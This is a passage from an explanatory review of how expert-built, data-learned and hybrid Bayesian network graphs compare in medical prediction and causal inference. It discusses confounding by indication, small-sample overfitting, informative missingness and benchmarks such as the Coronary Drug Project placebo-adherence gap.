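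Clinicians drew one graph by naming the direct influences on each variable. Six more came from data alone. Two hybrids came from CaMML, a learning program that accepts expert input. For one hybrid, the researchers gave CaMML only the time order: the patient's condition, then treatment, then survival. For the other, they supplied the clinicians' views on pairs of variables, such as "A directly influences B".

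The researchers tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into ten equal groups, built each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. The clinicians' graph stayed fixed throughout, but its probabilities came from the same nine groups as the other models'.

| Model | AUC | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
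| Logistic regression, a standard formula with no graph | 0.812 | 77.0% |
| Six learned graphs | 0.793 to 0.810 | 73.1% to 76.9% |
| Hybrid with time order | 0.806 | 74.3% |
| Hybrid with advice on pairs | 0.805 | 74.3% |
| Clinicians' graph | 0.749 | 68.3% |

Predicting death for every patient would be right 67% of the time, so by that measure the clinicians' graph barely helped. CaMML scored 0.806 without expert advice, and adding advice improved its arrows but not its predictions. The learned graph that fitted the data best had arrows that contradicted the order of events, and for their work on treatment the researchers chose the hybrid graph with time order instead.

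Sesen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' graph lacked dependencies present in the data. The clinicians drew few links among the pre-treatment variables, but those omissions probably can't explain the low AUC. Survival comes last, so presumably no arrows lead out of it. Every patient also had a value for every variable, because the researchers counted "missing" as a value. When both conditions hold, the prediction comes from a single row of the survival table, and links elsewhere in the graph don't affect it.

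That leaves the arrows into survival, and the clinicians drew more of these than the hybrids contained. If those arrows came from age, performance status, number of other illnesses, tumour stage and treatment, each with a "missing" value, the survival table would have 24,948 rows, or about four patients per row. Adding tumour type would make it about 349,000 rows, three times the number of patients. The clinicians could have been right about every cause and their graph could still have predicted less well than the hybrids, because even this dataset was too small to estimate the probabilities in their table. The same graph might have done better with a rule like noisy-OR, which needs far fewer numbers, but every network in the study used full tables.

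### Predicting survival from the blanks

About a third of the values in the audit were missing. To test whether the missing values carried information, the researchers replaced every entry with a 1 or 0 indicating whether it was recorded. Logistic regression predicted survival from these indicators with an AUC of 0.72, without using the actual ages, stages or test results.

Missingness is called informative when the absence of a value tells us something about the patient. For example, staff may skip a breathing test for a patient who is plainly too ill for an operation, so a missing test value suggests a poor outlook. The researchers gave missing entries their own value because filling them in with estimates from similar patients would have hidden that signal and might have biased the results.

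The clinicians' graph, at 0.749, was therefore only slightly better than a model given only which values were missing. The missing values may also explain part of the learned graphs' lead. A clinician asked whether lung capacity affects survival thinks about lungs and is unlikely to draw an arrow because of which patients get measured, but an algorithm can draw one for either reason. The study doesn't show how much of the lead came from biology and how much from staff's recording habits, and a hospital with different habits would benefit only from the part that came from biology.

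### Why the network kept choosing surgery

Sesen and colleagues next used the time-order hybrid to recommend treatments for 4,020 patients who had complete records and had received a treatment classed as curative. For each patient, they estimated one-year survival under eight treatment plans and recommended the plan with the highest estimate.

The network's recommendation matched the recorded treatment exactly in 29% of cases. Counting partial matches raised this to 76%, but the rule for partial matches was lenient. If a patient had surgery and the network chose surgery followed by chemotherapy, that counted as a partial match, so a system that always chose surgery would score well.

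The network never ranked radiotherapy alone or chemotherapy alone first, and it favoured surgery at every stage of the disease, although fewer patients are suitable for an operation as the cancer advances. The likely cause is **confounding by indication**, which makes a treatment look better or worse than it is because doctors choose who receives it. Disagreement with doctors would not by itself show that the network was wrong, since the doctors may be wrong.

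The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients with identical records. Surgeons can see which patients are fit and which are frail, but nobody enters this in the database.

| Patients | Surgery | Alive at one year | No surgery | Alive at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 150 | 120 (80%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Frail | 50 | 10 (20%) | 750 | 225 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 130 (65%) | 800 | 260 (33%) |

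Surgery helps the fit patients and harms the frail ones. A network given only the bottom row would estimate that surgery doubles the chance of survival, and would recommend it for everyone. If surgeons operated on everyone, 320 of the 1,000 patients would be alive after a year, compared with 390 under the surgeons' own choices.

The network's forecasts could still be excellent. As long as surgeons keep choosing patients the same way, "had surgery" predicts a good outcome because it means a surgeon judged the patient fit. The link fails only when somebody uses it to choose the treatment. The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is, as with strong drugs that doctors reserve for the sickest patients.

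The real audit recorded performance status and lung capacity. It lacked heart function, the risk of dying from the operation and the likely quality of life afterwards, although guidelines recommend that doctors consider all three. The researchers deleted every arrow into treatment before querying the network, which is the standard way to represent a treatment assigned regardless of the patient's condition. But this corrects only for the recorded reasons for choosing a treatment. If a patient's other variables are all known, deleting the arrows doesn't change the answer, because the survival estimate still comes from the same row of the network's table.

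Two other problems probably added to the bias. Of the patients who had surgery followed by chemotherapy, 81% were alive after a year, but this group excludes anyone who died before chemotherapy could start. The network also recommended two plans that combined surgery with earlier chemotherapy to a significant number of patients, although only about one patient in 1,000 in the database had received each plan. Estimates from so few people vary widely by chance, so picking the highest of eight estimates tends to select one that is too high.

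Exact agreement rose substantially when the researchers excluded patients who had had surgery and removed surgery from the options. Combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy then usually ranked first, with chemotherapy alone ranking first for only two patients. Doctors may well give the combination to fitter patients too.

Sesen and colleagues propose adding a "suitability for surgery" variable once the audit collects the necessary information. Until then, a clinician can draw the variable in the graph and mark it as unrecorded, so readers can see that these data don't support a comparison of treatments.

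### A smaller dataset where the experts won

In *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?*, Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2018) ran up to 14 learning algorithms on the variables from networks that specialists had already drawn. One network predicts violence in the six months after patients leave medium secure psychiatric care, with 52 variables and 386 patients. Another predicts violent reoffending among the 953 released prisoners described earlier. The table compares the experts' graph with the best learned graph for each outcome.

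| Outcome | Experts' graph (AUC) | Best learned graph (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients: any violence | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Psychiatric patients: violent conviction | 0.806 | 0.682 |
| Psychiatric patients: anger | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| Psychiatric patients: psychotic illness | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| Psychiatric patients: personality disorder | 0.838 | 0.767 |
| Prisoners: violence | 0.886 | 0.746 |
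| Prisoners: anger | 0.624 | 0.755 |

The expert-built graphs were clearly better at predicting violence, the outcome both networks were built for. They led even though the best learned graph was chosen after seeing the scores, which favours the algorithms. Most of the algorithms scored between 0.55 and 0.60 for violence among the psychiatric patients. But there are several reasons to doubt the size of the experts' lead.

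The most serious weakness is the lack of cross-validation, which the software did not offer. Constantinou and colleagues used the same patients to fill in each network's probability tables and to test it, and they acknowledge that some scores may be inflated as a result. This favours complicated graphs. If violence had eight yes-or-no parents, its table would have 256 rows for 386 patients, and many rows would describe only one person. The network would then score well on that person because the row was filled in from their own outcome.

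The experts' psychiatric graph was much more complicated than the learned graphs. It had 83 arrows, while the learned graphs had between 23 and 48. It scored about 38,400 on the software's measure of complexity, which also reflects the size of the tables, and no learned graph scored above 900.

A wrong graph can score higher than the true one on this kind of test, as happened with another of the networks, a model of the London housing market. Its data were simulated, so the true graph was known. With 25,000 cases, one algorithm produced a graph with 21 false arrows that still predicted landlords' profits better than the true graph did, with an AUC of 0.975 against 0.962.

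Another reason violent convictions are weak evidence is that the data contain only nine. Each convicted patient accounts for one ninth of the AUC, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.12 gap between the experts and the best algorithm. Accuracy doesn't help compare the graphs either. All the learned graphs scored exactly 89.1% for convictions, probably because they predicted the most common outcome for everyone, and the experts' graph scored 88.9%.

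The algorithms were also at a disadvantage. The researchers ran them all on default settings, and when an algorithm left an arrow's direction undecided, the software sometimes chose it at random. The data covered only 386 patients, few enough that independence tests could delete real links. Still, most algorithms had an AUC below 0.60 even on the patients used to build their networks, which suggests that they found almost nothing connected to violence. Cross-validation would not have fixed this failure. The study doesn't show how far the expert-built network's AUC of 0.843 would have fallen on new patients.

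### How much a score can fall on new patients

Osong, Hasannejadasl and colleagues (2024), in *The value of PROMs for predicting erectile dysfunction in prostate cancer patients*, built a network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would have erectile dysfunction a year after diagnosis. Doctors drew one graph of clinical variables and another of patients' own answers to a questionnaire. The researchers edited both, using graphs learned from data and the literature, and then joined them. They estimated the network's probabilities from 505 patients at 45 Dutch hospitals and tested it on 216 patients at 20 others.

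| Graph | Parents of the outcome | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Patients' answers | 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Both combined | 6 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Combining the graphs appeared to raise the AUC from 0.82 to 0.94, but in the new hospitals it rose only to 0.84. The combined network's probabilities also matched the real frequencies closely in the training hospitals but poorly in the new ones. Even six parents with three values each would give the outcome's table 729 rows, more than the number of training patients. The 0.10 drop in AUC is nearly as large as the experts' 0.125 lead in predicting violence among the psychiatric patients, and the psychiatric network had fewer patients and many more arrows.

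Osong and colleagues don't report separate scores for the doctors' original graphs or the purely learned ones, so we can't tell which source helped more. Their editing does show a risk of using data from a small study to reject doctors' judgments. The doctors had drawn most of the clinical variables as direct causes of erectile dysfunction, but the algorithm kept only the link from treatment. The researchers then removed smoking, alcohol, diabetes and cardiovascular disease because the learned graph did not connect them to the outcome, although they say the literature suggests such links. With only 505 men, a missing link is weak evidence that diabetes has no effect.

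### What hybrids gain from expert advice

The lung cancer hybrids predicted no better than CaMML on its own, but prediction isn't the only reason to add expert advice. *Incorporating expert knowledge when learning Bayesian network structure* (Flores, Nicholson and colleagues, 2011) used CaMML to study heart failure in a survey of 14,456 older people in four US states. The survey had no variable for a diagnosis of heart failure and no dates for past illnesses. The researchers ran the program 30 times with each kind of advice and compared the resulting graphs, but did not test prediction.

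Without advice, each graph had about 64 arrows, but only 15 appeared in all 30 graphs. In 40% of the runs, the graph showed taking blood pressure medicine as a cause of the patient's sex. The graphs broke the time order (background facts, then past illness, then current health) in 48 places on average. After the researchers supplied that order and merged two groups of background variables, the average fell to about one.

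Detailed advice achieved much less. One doctor filled in a large grid of relationships, including 84 direct causal arrows. On average, 71 of the doctor's statements conflicted with the graphs learned without advice, and about 67 still conflicted when the program treated the statements as 99% certain. Some of these conflicts probably came from the doctor's mistakes. At first the doctor drew an arrow from taking insulin to having diabetes, since a patient on insulin must be diabetic, but the arrow should run from diabetes to insulin.

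The doctor preferred the graph built with both kinds of advice to the graph built with time order alone in almost every place where the two differed. The combined graph was based partly on the doctor's own opinions, so this preference is not independent confirmation. A safer conclusion is that sorting variables by time, which takes an expert a few minutes, removed most of the absurd arrows.

A hybrid also came first, narrowly, in a comparison from outside medicine. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2021) used data on 11,739 households, with local residents as the experts. It compared predictions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

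| Graph | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Drawn by residents | 0.1321 |
| Learned from data | 0.0851 |
| Learned, starting from the residents' graph | 0.0846 |

Lack of food was uncommon, affecting 113 of 1,175 households (9.6%) in one test sample. Predicting 9.6% for every household would score about 0.087. The learned and hybrid graphs therefore barely improved on this baseline, and the residents' graph did worse. On a stricter measure, only the hybrid graph beat the baseline.

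The residents' graph had many more arrows than the learned one, which may have made it less accurate even where the arrows were right. To avoid false zeros, the researchers added one imaginary household to each outcome in every row of the tables. If a row contained only one real household, and that household had enough food, the network would put the risk for similar households at one in three, over three times the average. The cross-validation also somewhat favoured the learned and hybrid graphs, because the researchers had built both from all the households, including those in the test, and recalculated only the probabilities in each round.

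When interventions were simulated on the residents' graph and the learned graph, more employment made a household less likely to have enough food. In the hybrid, it had a small benefit, which agrees better with other studies. But all three graphs implied that eating wild foods makes a household less likely to have enough food. Eyre and colleagues suspect that this arrow should be reversed, since hungry households may turn to foraging. Confounding by indication similarly makes a response to a problem look like its cause.

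### Different graphs with the same score

Two graphs can predict equally well and still have very different arrows. Nolan's master's thesis, *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), used three algorithms to learn networks for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die in hospital. Each network had only nine variables, yet turning any one into another took at least 21 changes (adding, removing or reversing an arrow). All three had an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.775 for logistic regression.

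A doctor could use any of the models to identify patients at risk, but not to decide how to change their care. Nolan therefore used an expert-drawn graph to estimate the effect of vaccination. The death rate was 5.6 percentage points lower among vaccinated patients in a simple comparison, and 4.6 points lower after adjusting for the causes in the graph. Nolan describes these figures as a demonstration, partly because some common causes were not recorded.

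### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their scores can't simply be averaged.

| Study | Records | Outcome | Experts | Learned | Hybrid | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesen and colleagues | 117,426 | One-year survival | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.806 | Patients held back in turn |
| Constantinou and colleagues | 386 | Violence after discharge | 0.843 | 0.718 | None | The same patients |
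| Osong and colleagues | 721 | Erectile dysfunction at one year | Not reported | Not reported | 0.84 | Other hospitals |
| Nolan | Over 100,000 | Death in hospital | None | 0.760 | None | Patients held back once |

The algorithms did well on lung cancer and badly on violence because of sample size. With 386 patients and 52 variables, they leave out weak links that they would find with 100,000 patients.

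The experts' graphs probably performed so differently in the two studies because of how many parents they gave the outcome. Experts asked what influences an outcome tend to name many things, which gives the outcome a huge probability table. This lowered the clinicians' graph's score in the lung cancer study, which used cross-validation, but raised the experts' graph's score in the psychiatric study, which tested it on the same patients used to fit it. Missing values may have strengthened both effects, since both teams treated "missing" as an extra value, and every extra value adds rows to the table.

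Neither result therefore shows whether clinicians or data are the better source on what causes what. The lung cancer study is the stronger evidence about prediction, because it tested new patients. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, with plentiful records, a clinician's graph with full tables predicts less well than a learned one, and logistic regression does as well as either. The evidence for small datasets is much weaker. Experts probably have an advantage there, since the algorithms found so little, but asking experts for the three or four most important causes of an outcome would be safer than asking for all of them.

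### Forecasting an outcome is not diagnosis

The four studies in the table all concern prognosis, or what will happen to a patient. The heart failure study had no diagnosis to predict, and the South African study classified households. The closest to a test of diagnosis is the psychiatric network's performance on two conditions. The learned graph was slightly better for psychotic illness, and the experts' graph was better for personality disorder. Both scores came from the patients used to build the networks.

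Diagnostic graphs usually have a different shape from prognostic ones. In a prognostic graph, the arrows run from the predictors to the outcome, so 12 yes-or-no predictors can give the outcome a probability table of 4,096 rows. In a diagnostic graph, the arrows usually run from the disease to its findings, so 12 findings need 12 tables of two rows each, and even a few hundred patients can provide enough data to fill them. An expert who lists every relevant finding therefore does much less harm in a diagnostic graph, where the greater danger is counting the same evidence twice.

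The lung cancer result is therefore weak evidence on whether clinicians or algorithms draw better diagnostic graphs. A fair test would limit both to the same number of parents and test their graphs on patients from hospitals that neither had used. It would also need diagnoses confirmed independently of the original doctors, who may have missed cases.

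## Learned links checked against clinicians and known causal effects

Graphs with very different arrows can predict equally well, so a good prediction score does not show which arrows stand for causes. Some researchers have therefore judged the arrows themselves, either by comparing a learned graph with what experts believe or by using it to estimate an effect whose true size they already know.

### Two experts and an algorithm in Denmark

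In *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models*, Petersen and colleagues (2023) compared expert-built and data-learned graphs using the Metropolit study, which followed a cohort of Danish men from 1953 to 2017. Two specialists built graphs from theory and earlier research. To learn a graph from the data, the researchers ran temporal PC, a version of the PC algorithm that never draws an arrow backwards in time, so an illness at 50 cannot be a cause of school marks at 12.

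The algorithm found some of the experts' links but not all of them. It also drew links that the experts had not.

Temporal PC was especially good at finding the direct links in which the experts had high confidence. This is encouraging but unsurprising. Strong effects are easy to detect in data, so earlier researchers have usually found them and specialists already feel sure of them. These are therefore the links that a hospital least needs an algorithm to find.

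In *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025) note that PC tends to draw few links, and that a graph with too few is more likely to bias a later estimate of a treatment's effect. Their alternative method scores whole graphs, and gives minus infinity to any graph that breaks the time order. In simulations, it found considerably more of the true links than temporal PC did, and about the same share of the links it drew were correct.

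### How much agreement chance would produce

A graph drawn at random would also share some links with the experts' graph. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives an example with five variables, where the true graph links 8 of the 10 possible pairs. Petersen generated 1,000 random graphs with seven links each. In the typical one, 86% of the links were correct and 75% of the true links were present, results that would look respectable in a study of a real algorithm.

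The number of shared links to expect from guessing, ignoring direction, is:

expected shared links = (learned links × expert links) / possible pairs

A diabetes study, *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues, 2024), provides all the numbers needed for this formula. It used 22 variables from a telephone survey of 253,680 people in the United States. One clinical expert listed 37 causal links with high confidence, 14 with moderate confidence and 5 with low confidence. The researchers tried 14 algorithms and got usable graphs from 11. They combined these into an average graph with 75 arrows, leaving out any arrow that appeared in fewer than four of the 11.

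The average graph joined 20 of the 37 high-confidence pairs. The 22 variables form 231 pairs, so placing 75 links at random would join about 12 of the 37 (75 × 37 / 231). Well under 1% of random graphs would join 20 or more, so the algorithms clearly did better than chance. But they matched only about eight more pairs than guessing would, and three of the 20 arrows point the opposite way from the expert's.

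| Expert's high-confidence arrow | In the average learned graph |
|---|---|
| Body mass index → high blood pressure | Same direction |
| High blood pressure → heart disease | Same direction |
| Age → diabetes | Same direction |
| High cholesterol → diabetes | Reversed |
| Education → income | Reversed |
| Sex → diabetes | Missing |
| Physical activity → diabetes | Missing |

A likely reason the algorithms missed the link from sex to diabetes is that the link is weak once they account for a person's weight, blood pressure and general health. Zahoor and colleagues suggest instead that the algorithms missed it because the survey did not record hormones or metabolism. But if sex affects diabetes through something unrecorded, the effect is direct among the recorded variables, and a correct graph should still contain the arrow.

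The expert and the algorithms can also agree and be wrong. Both drew an arrow from general health to diabetes, although diabetes also damages health. The researchers knew this but left out the reverse arrow because it would have created a loop. When they simulated a change in general health, most of the learned graphs predicted a change in education, which most adults completed years before the survey. A rule that later events cannot cause earlier ones would have prevented that error.

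The study had only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have listed the same 37 links. It also confirms that predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a graph's arrows are correct. The learned graphs differed greatly, and in one of them diabetes depended on none of the other variables, yet they predicted who had diabetes about equally well.

### Judging a link after seeing it

After their main comparison, Petersen and colleagues judged most of the links that appeared only in the algorithm's graph to be plausible. They concluded that an algorithm may suggest causes that experts have overlooked. This may be right, but people can usually think of a reason for a link once they have seen it.

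*Contribution Of Structure Learning Algorithms In Epidemiology* (2024) compares experts with three algorithms on what leads people to see a doctor, using a survey of 3,006 adults in the Paris region. One algorithm usually drew the arrow from seeing a doctor to having a chronic disease. One reviewer could reject that arrow as backwards because illness sends people to the doctor, while another could accept it because people often learn from a doctor that they have a chronic disease. Since both judgments are sensible, a hospital learns very little from a reviewer calling a link "plausible".

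Two of the algorithms also made gender an effect of seeing a doctor. The researchers corrected this by forbidding arrows into gender, which reversed the link but did not remove it. They warn that such corrections can become circular, because an expert adjusts the graph to fit existing knowledge and people then read the adjusted graph as confirming that knowledge.

Avoiding learned links would not remove confirmation bias, since an expert who checks only textbook links will not find new ones. Petersen, Osler and Ekstrøm argue in an earlier paper on temporal PC, *Data-Driven Model Building for Life Course Epidemiology*, that models fixed in advance mostly test familiar ideas, which could itself lead to this bias.

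A fairer review would mix the learned links with randomly chosen pairs of variables and hide which were which. Suppose a reviewer calls 15 of 20 learned links plausible. If they also accept 12 of 20 random pairs, the review is weak evidence for the algorithm. If they accept only 3 of the random pairs, the learned links are worth investigating further.

Even a blinded reviewer may judge a link with the wrong set of variables in mind. Didelez (2025), in *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk*, points out that experts seldom know about single arrows, partly because the studies they have read may have measured different variables. In a published commentary on the Metropolit study, Didelez had also asked about the meeting where the experts reached their consensus, and Petersen and colleagues discussed the question in their reply. A consensus can hide disagreement. If two experts disagreed about a link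 and one gave way, an algorithm that matched that expert's original view would be scored as wrong.

Researchers can also let their own algorithm act as the judge. *A novel method for Causal Structure Discovery from EHR data* (2020) compares a new algorithm's graph of type 2 diabetes, which had 69 links, with the 86 links from an established algorithm. The two shared 39 links, and the researchers had already judged another 10 of the 86 to be the wrong way round. That left 37 that only the older algorithm had found:

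- 14 ran in both directions, so the researchers counted them as associations and not causes.
- 15 joined variables that the new graph already connected through a common cause or an indirect route.
- 8 were incorrect in the opinion of clinical experts.

Only the last group had an external check. Dismissing the 15 links assumes that the new algorithm was right about the common causes and indirect routes, which was part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

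### Physicians' ratings of learned symptoms

In *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues came closer to a blinded review. They used records of 273,174 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to learn which of 491 symptoms each of 156 diseases causes. A program searched the notes and billing codes for each disease and symptom, ignoring negated mentions such as "no fever".

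They then ranked the possible links with three statistical models. Naive Bayes takes one disease at a time and compares how common a symptom is in patients with and without the disease. Logistic regression predicts each disease from all the symptoms. The third model, a Bayesian network with the noisy-OR rule, fits all the diseases together.

The researchers pooled the top suggestions from the two better models with the symptoms listed in Google's health knowledge graph, which doctors helped compile for web searches. A physician rated each symptom without knowing its source, choosing whether the disease "always", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" causes it. The researchers also scored all three models against Google's graph alone. The table shows precision, the share of suggested links that were correct, at the point where each model had found half of the correct links.

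| Standard | Noisy-OR | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's ratings | 87% | 80% | Not rated |
| Google's graph | 23% | 18% | 13% |

The models rank in the same order under both standards, but the scores differ so much that neither set means much alone. Google's graph is incomplete. For example, it omits sore throat as a symptom of a middle ear infection. The physician's standard was generous because even links rated "rarely" counted as correct, including heartburn as a symptom of gallstones.

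When noisy-OR had found 60% of the correct links (its recall), its precision was still 85%. That recall is probably too high, because the researchers counted any link outside the pooled suggestions as irrelevant. One physician rated everything, and a second, who rated 15 diseases, broadly agreed (correlation 0.74).

The task was also easier than learning a whole causal graph. The researchers had already sorted the variables into diseases and symptoms and allowed arrows only from disease to symptom, so no model could reverse an arrow or mistake one disease's effect on another disease for a symptom. The 85% is evidence that emergency records can supply a useful list of symptoms, but not that an algorithm can work out which way the arrows point.

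The false links fell into recognisable kinds:

- **Age.** Naive Bayes and logistic regression both gave bone loss as a symptom of shingles. Old age makes both more common.
- **Vagueness.** Noisy-OR favoured general symptoms. For gallstones it put "pain" and "nausea" ahead of cramping from gallstones, which is correct but of little help in telling one disease from another.
- **Circumstances.** The noisy-OR list for bed bug bites includes substance abuse and hallucination, though with very low scores. Poor housing may explain why these occur in the same patients.

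Noisy-OR avoids some of the errors caused by age because it models all of a patient's diseases together. If a patient with shingles also has another disease that causes bone loss, the model can attribute the bone loss to that disease. This works only if the patient's record includes the other disease.

Correct links also went missing because of how staff write. The team dropped 34% of the symptoms in Google's graph because the program found fewer than ten mentions of each. One was the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which staff spelled in too many ways for the program to recognise.

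Rotmensch and colleagues propose that a clinician check the suggested links and reject the false ones, which would mean discarding fewer than two in ten. They say the remaining links would have perfect precision. But this precision would be judged only by that clinician's standard, so any false link that physicians generally believe would remain.

### Patients for whom the links are least reliable

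*Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs* (Chen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) used the same emergency records to find where the noisy-OR graph failed. The graph did worst on diseases that usually occur alongside others. Patients with obesity had 4.3 recorded diseases on average, compared with 3.0 across all diseases, and the graph's F1 score for obesity was only 0.11. When a patient has several diseases, it is hard to tell which one caused a symptom, and one of the diseases may have caused another.

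They also learned a separate graph for each age group. The score below summarises precision and recall against Google's graph, and a perfect match would score 1.

| Age of patients | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 273,174 | 0.340 |
| Under 21 | 15,467 | 0.197 |
| 21 to 44 | 97,510 | 0.304 |
| 45 to 64 | 90,739 | 0.310 |
| 65 to 84 | 51,550 | 0.239 |
| 85 and over | 17,909 | 0.165 |

Small samples explain part of this pattern, since the youngest and oldest groups had the fewest visits and the lowest scores. Older patients also tend to have more diseases at once, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Diseases may also look different in old age, so a graph that is correct for older patients could still score lower against a list written for the general public.

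The obvious remedies did not help. Adding age and sex to the model left the overall score almost unchanged, at 0.339. Models that could capture more complicated relationships scored about 0.25. Models learned from the same patients' complete hospital records (7.4 million notes) scored between 0.31 and 0.32. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller set of emergency notes may be more informative than a patient's whole history because emergency staff deliberately ask about current symptoms and record them. Emergency notes are likely to be worse for long-term conditions, which staff may not mention if they are unrelated to the emergency.

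### A trial with a known answer

All of these comparisons use human opinion as the standard. Didelez argues that the ultimate test of a causal claim is to intervene and see what happens. Even a graph that beats random guessing has only been shown to fit the data. Researchers can rarely intervene on every variable in a graph, but they sometimes already know the effect of one intervention.

The Coronary Drug Project tested drugs to prevent death in men who had already had a heart attack. In 1980 the investigators reported that, among the men given a placebo, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The placebo itself could hardly have caused this difference. The men who took it faithfully were presumably healthier or more careful in other ways, which affected both their pill-taking and their survival.

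This makes the trial a good test for a causal graph. A correct graph should identify the common causes of pill-taking and death, and adjusting for them should reduce the gap to about zero. Any remaining gap is due to bias or chance. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, found that modern methods made valid adjustment possible. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024) reports that better choices of variables and methods have cut the gap to 2.5 percentage points.

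Gururaghavendran and Murray (2024), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, asked whether a novice could do as well by letting an algorithm choose the variables. They ran four algorithms on 39 facts recorded about the men at the start of the trial. These were PC, FCI, FGES (which builds a graph by adding and then removing links to improve its score) and GRaSP (which searches for an ordering of the variables that needs few links).

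They varied the choices a novice would have to make. One was how strong the evidence for a link had to be, with cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.20. Another was whether to supply a time order, such as age and race first, then other baseline facts, then pill-taking, then death. They also repeated the analyses on 100 random resamplings of the patients. In all, 17 set-ups produced 15 adjustment sets, or lists of variables to hold fixed.

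| Type of adjustment | Result with the algorithms' variables |
|---|---|
| Facts from the start of the trial only | About 36% of the bias removed, similar to earlier published results |
| Changes during the trial as well | More bias left than with the experts' variables |

Removing 36% of a 13-point gap would leave about 8 points, so the simpler analysis did badly regardless of who chose the variables. The second one matters more because a man whose heart is failing may stop taking his capsules and then die. In an analysis that uses only his health at the start of the trial, his death would be counted as an effect of the missed capsules.

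Only about half of the analyses were compatible with the correct answer of no effect. Gururaghavendran and Murray could identify these because they already knew the answer. A hospital estimating the effect of a new treatment would not know it, and could easily choose a cut-off or algorithm that gave a false result. The two researchers advise novices not to use these algorithms without help from someone who understands them.

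The experiment is weaker evidence about individual arrows. Combining the 100 resamplings often produced graphs with loops, so the researchers could not read an adjustment set from the graph in the usual way. They kept every variable that appeared as a possible cause of death or pill-taking in at least one resampling. This rule can admit many variables, because even one with a 3% chance of appearing in each resampling would have about a 95% chance of being kept. The final lists therefore depended on this rule as well as on the graphs, and a skilled user might have got better results from the same algorithms.

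Experts also need a method for drawing causal graphs. In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) tested several on the same placebo question. They mainly advise starting with a list of everything that could affect the outcome. A long list of causes probably hurt the clinicians' predictions in the lung cancer study, but when estimating a causal effect, leaving out a common cause is the greater danger because it biases the estimate no matter how many patients there are.

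Language models are hard to test on this trial because so much has been written about it. In the 2024 study of language models, researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude which variables an analysis should adjust for. Both answers placed the problem in the placebo group, a detail that was not in the question. The models had evidently learned about the trial in training, so a correct list could be recalled from Murray and Hernán's work.

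Some of the remaining bias may be impossible to remove with any graph of the recorded variables. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* examined the same problem in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study that recorded most of the usual risk factors for heart disease. Women who took their placebo faithfully again had better outcomes, and the recorded risk factors did not explain why, even after an exhaustive search. The missing factors may also influence who takes a real drug, so they could make that drug look better than it is even if clinicians and algorithms agreed on every link between the recorded variables.

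## Which variables keep working outside the original hospital data

In two large studies, patients who took their placebo reliably were more likely to survive, for reasons that nobody had recorded. Hospital records contain many variables like this, which predict well in those records but may stop predicting when patients, staff or equipment change. **Dataset shift** is any difference between the patients or practices a model was built on and those it is used on. How well a variable predicts after such a shift depends largely on why it predicts the disease or outcome.

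| Kind of variable | Examples | What can break its link |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Age, smoking, asthma | Staff start treating people who have the cause differently |
| Effect of the disease | Fever, high CRP | Patients take medicine that hides it, or another disease with the same effect spreads |
| Care-process variable | A blood culture order, the hour of a test | Staff change their habits |
| Marker of site or social position | Scanner type, insurance, race | The mix of hospitals or access to care changes |

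The right row for a variable depends on what the network predicts or diagnoses. High blood pressure is a cause in a network that predicts stroke, but it can be an effect in one that diagnoses kidney disease.

### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables from more than 250. The team built eight models using data from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

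The models did about equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model ranked as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died. The records covered only patients whom doctors had admitted, which forced an assumption that Cooper and colleagues stated openly: a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average.

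Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3% | 11% | 10.2% |

Asthma raises the risk of death both with and without intensive care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall. A model trained only on the overall death rates would recommend treating them at home, without the intensive care that had kept them alive. Their risk of death at home would be closer to 20% than to 6.5%.

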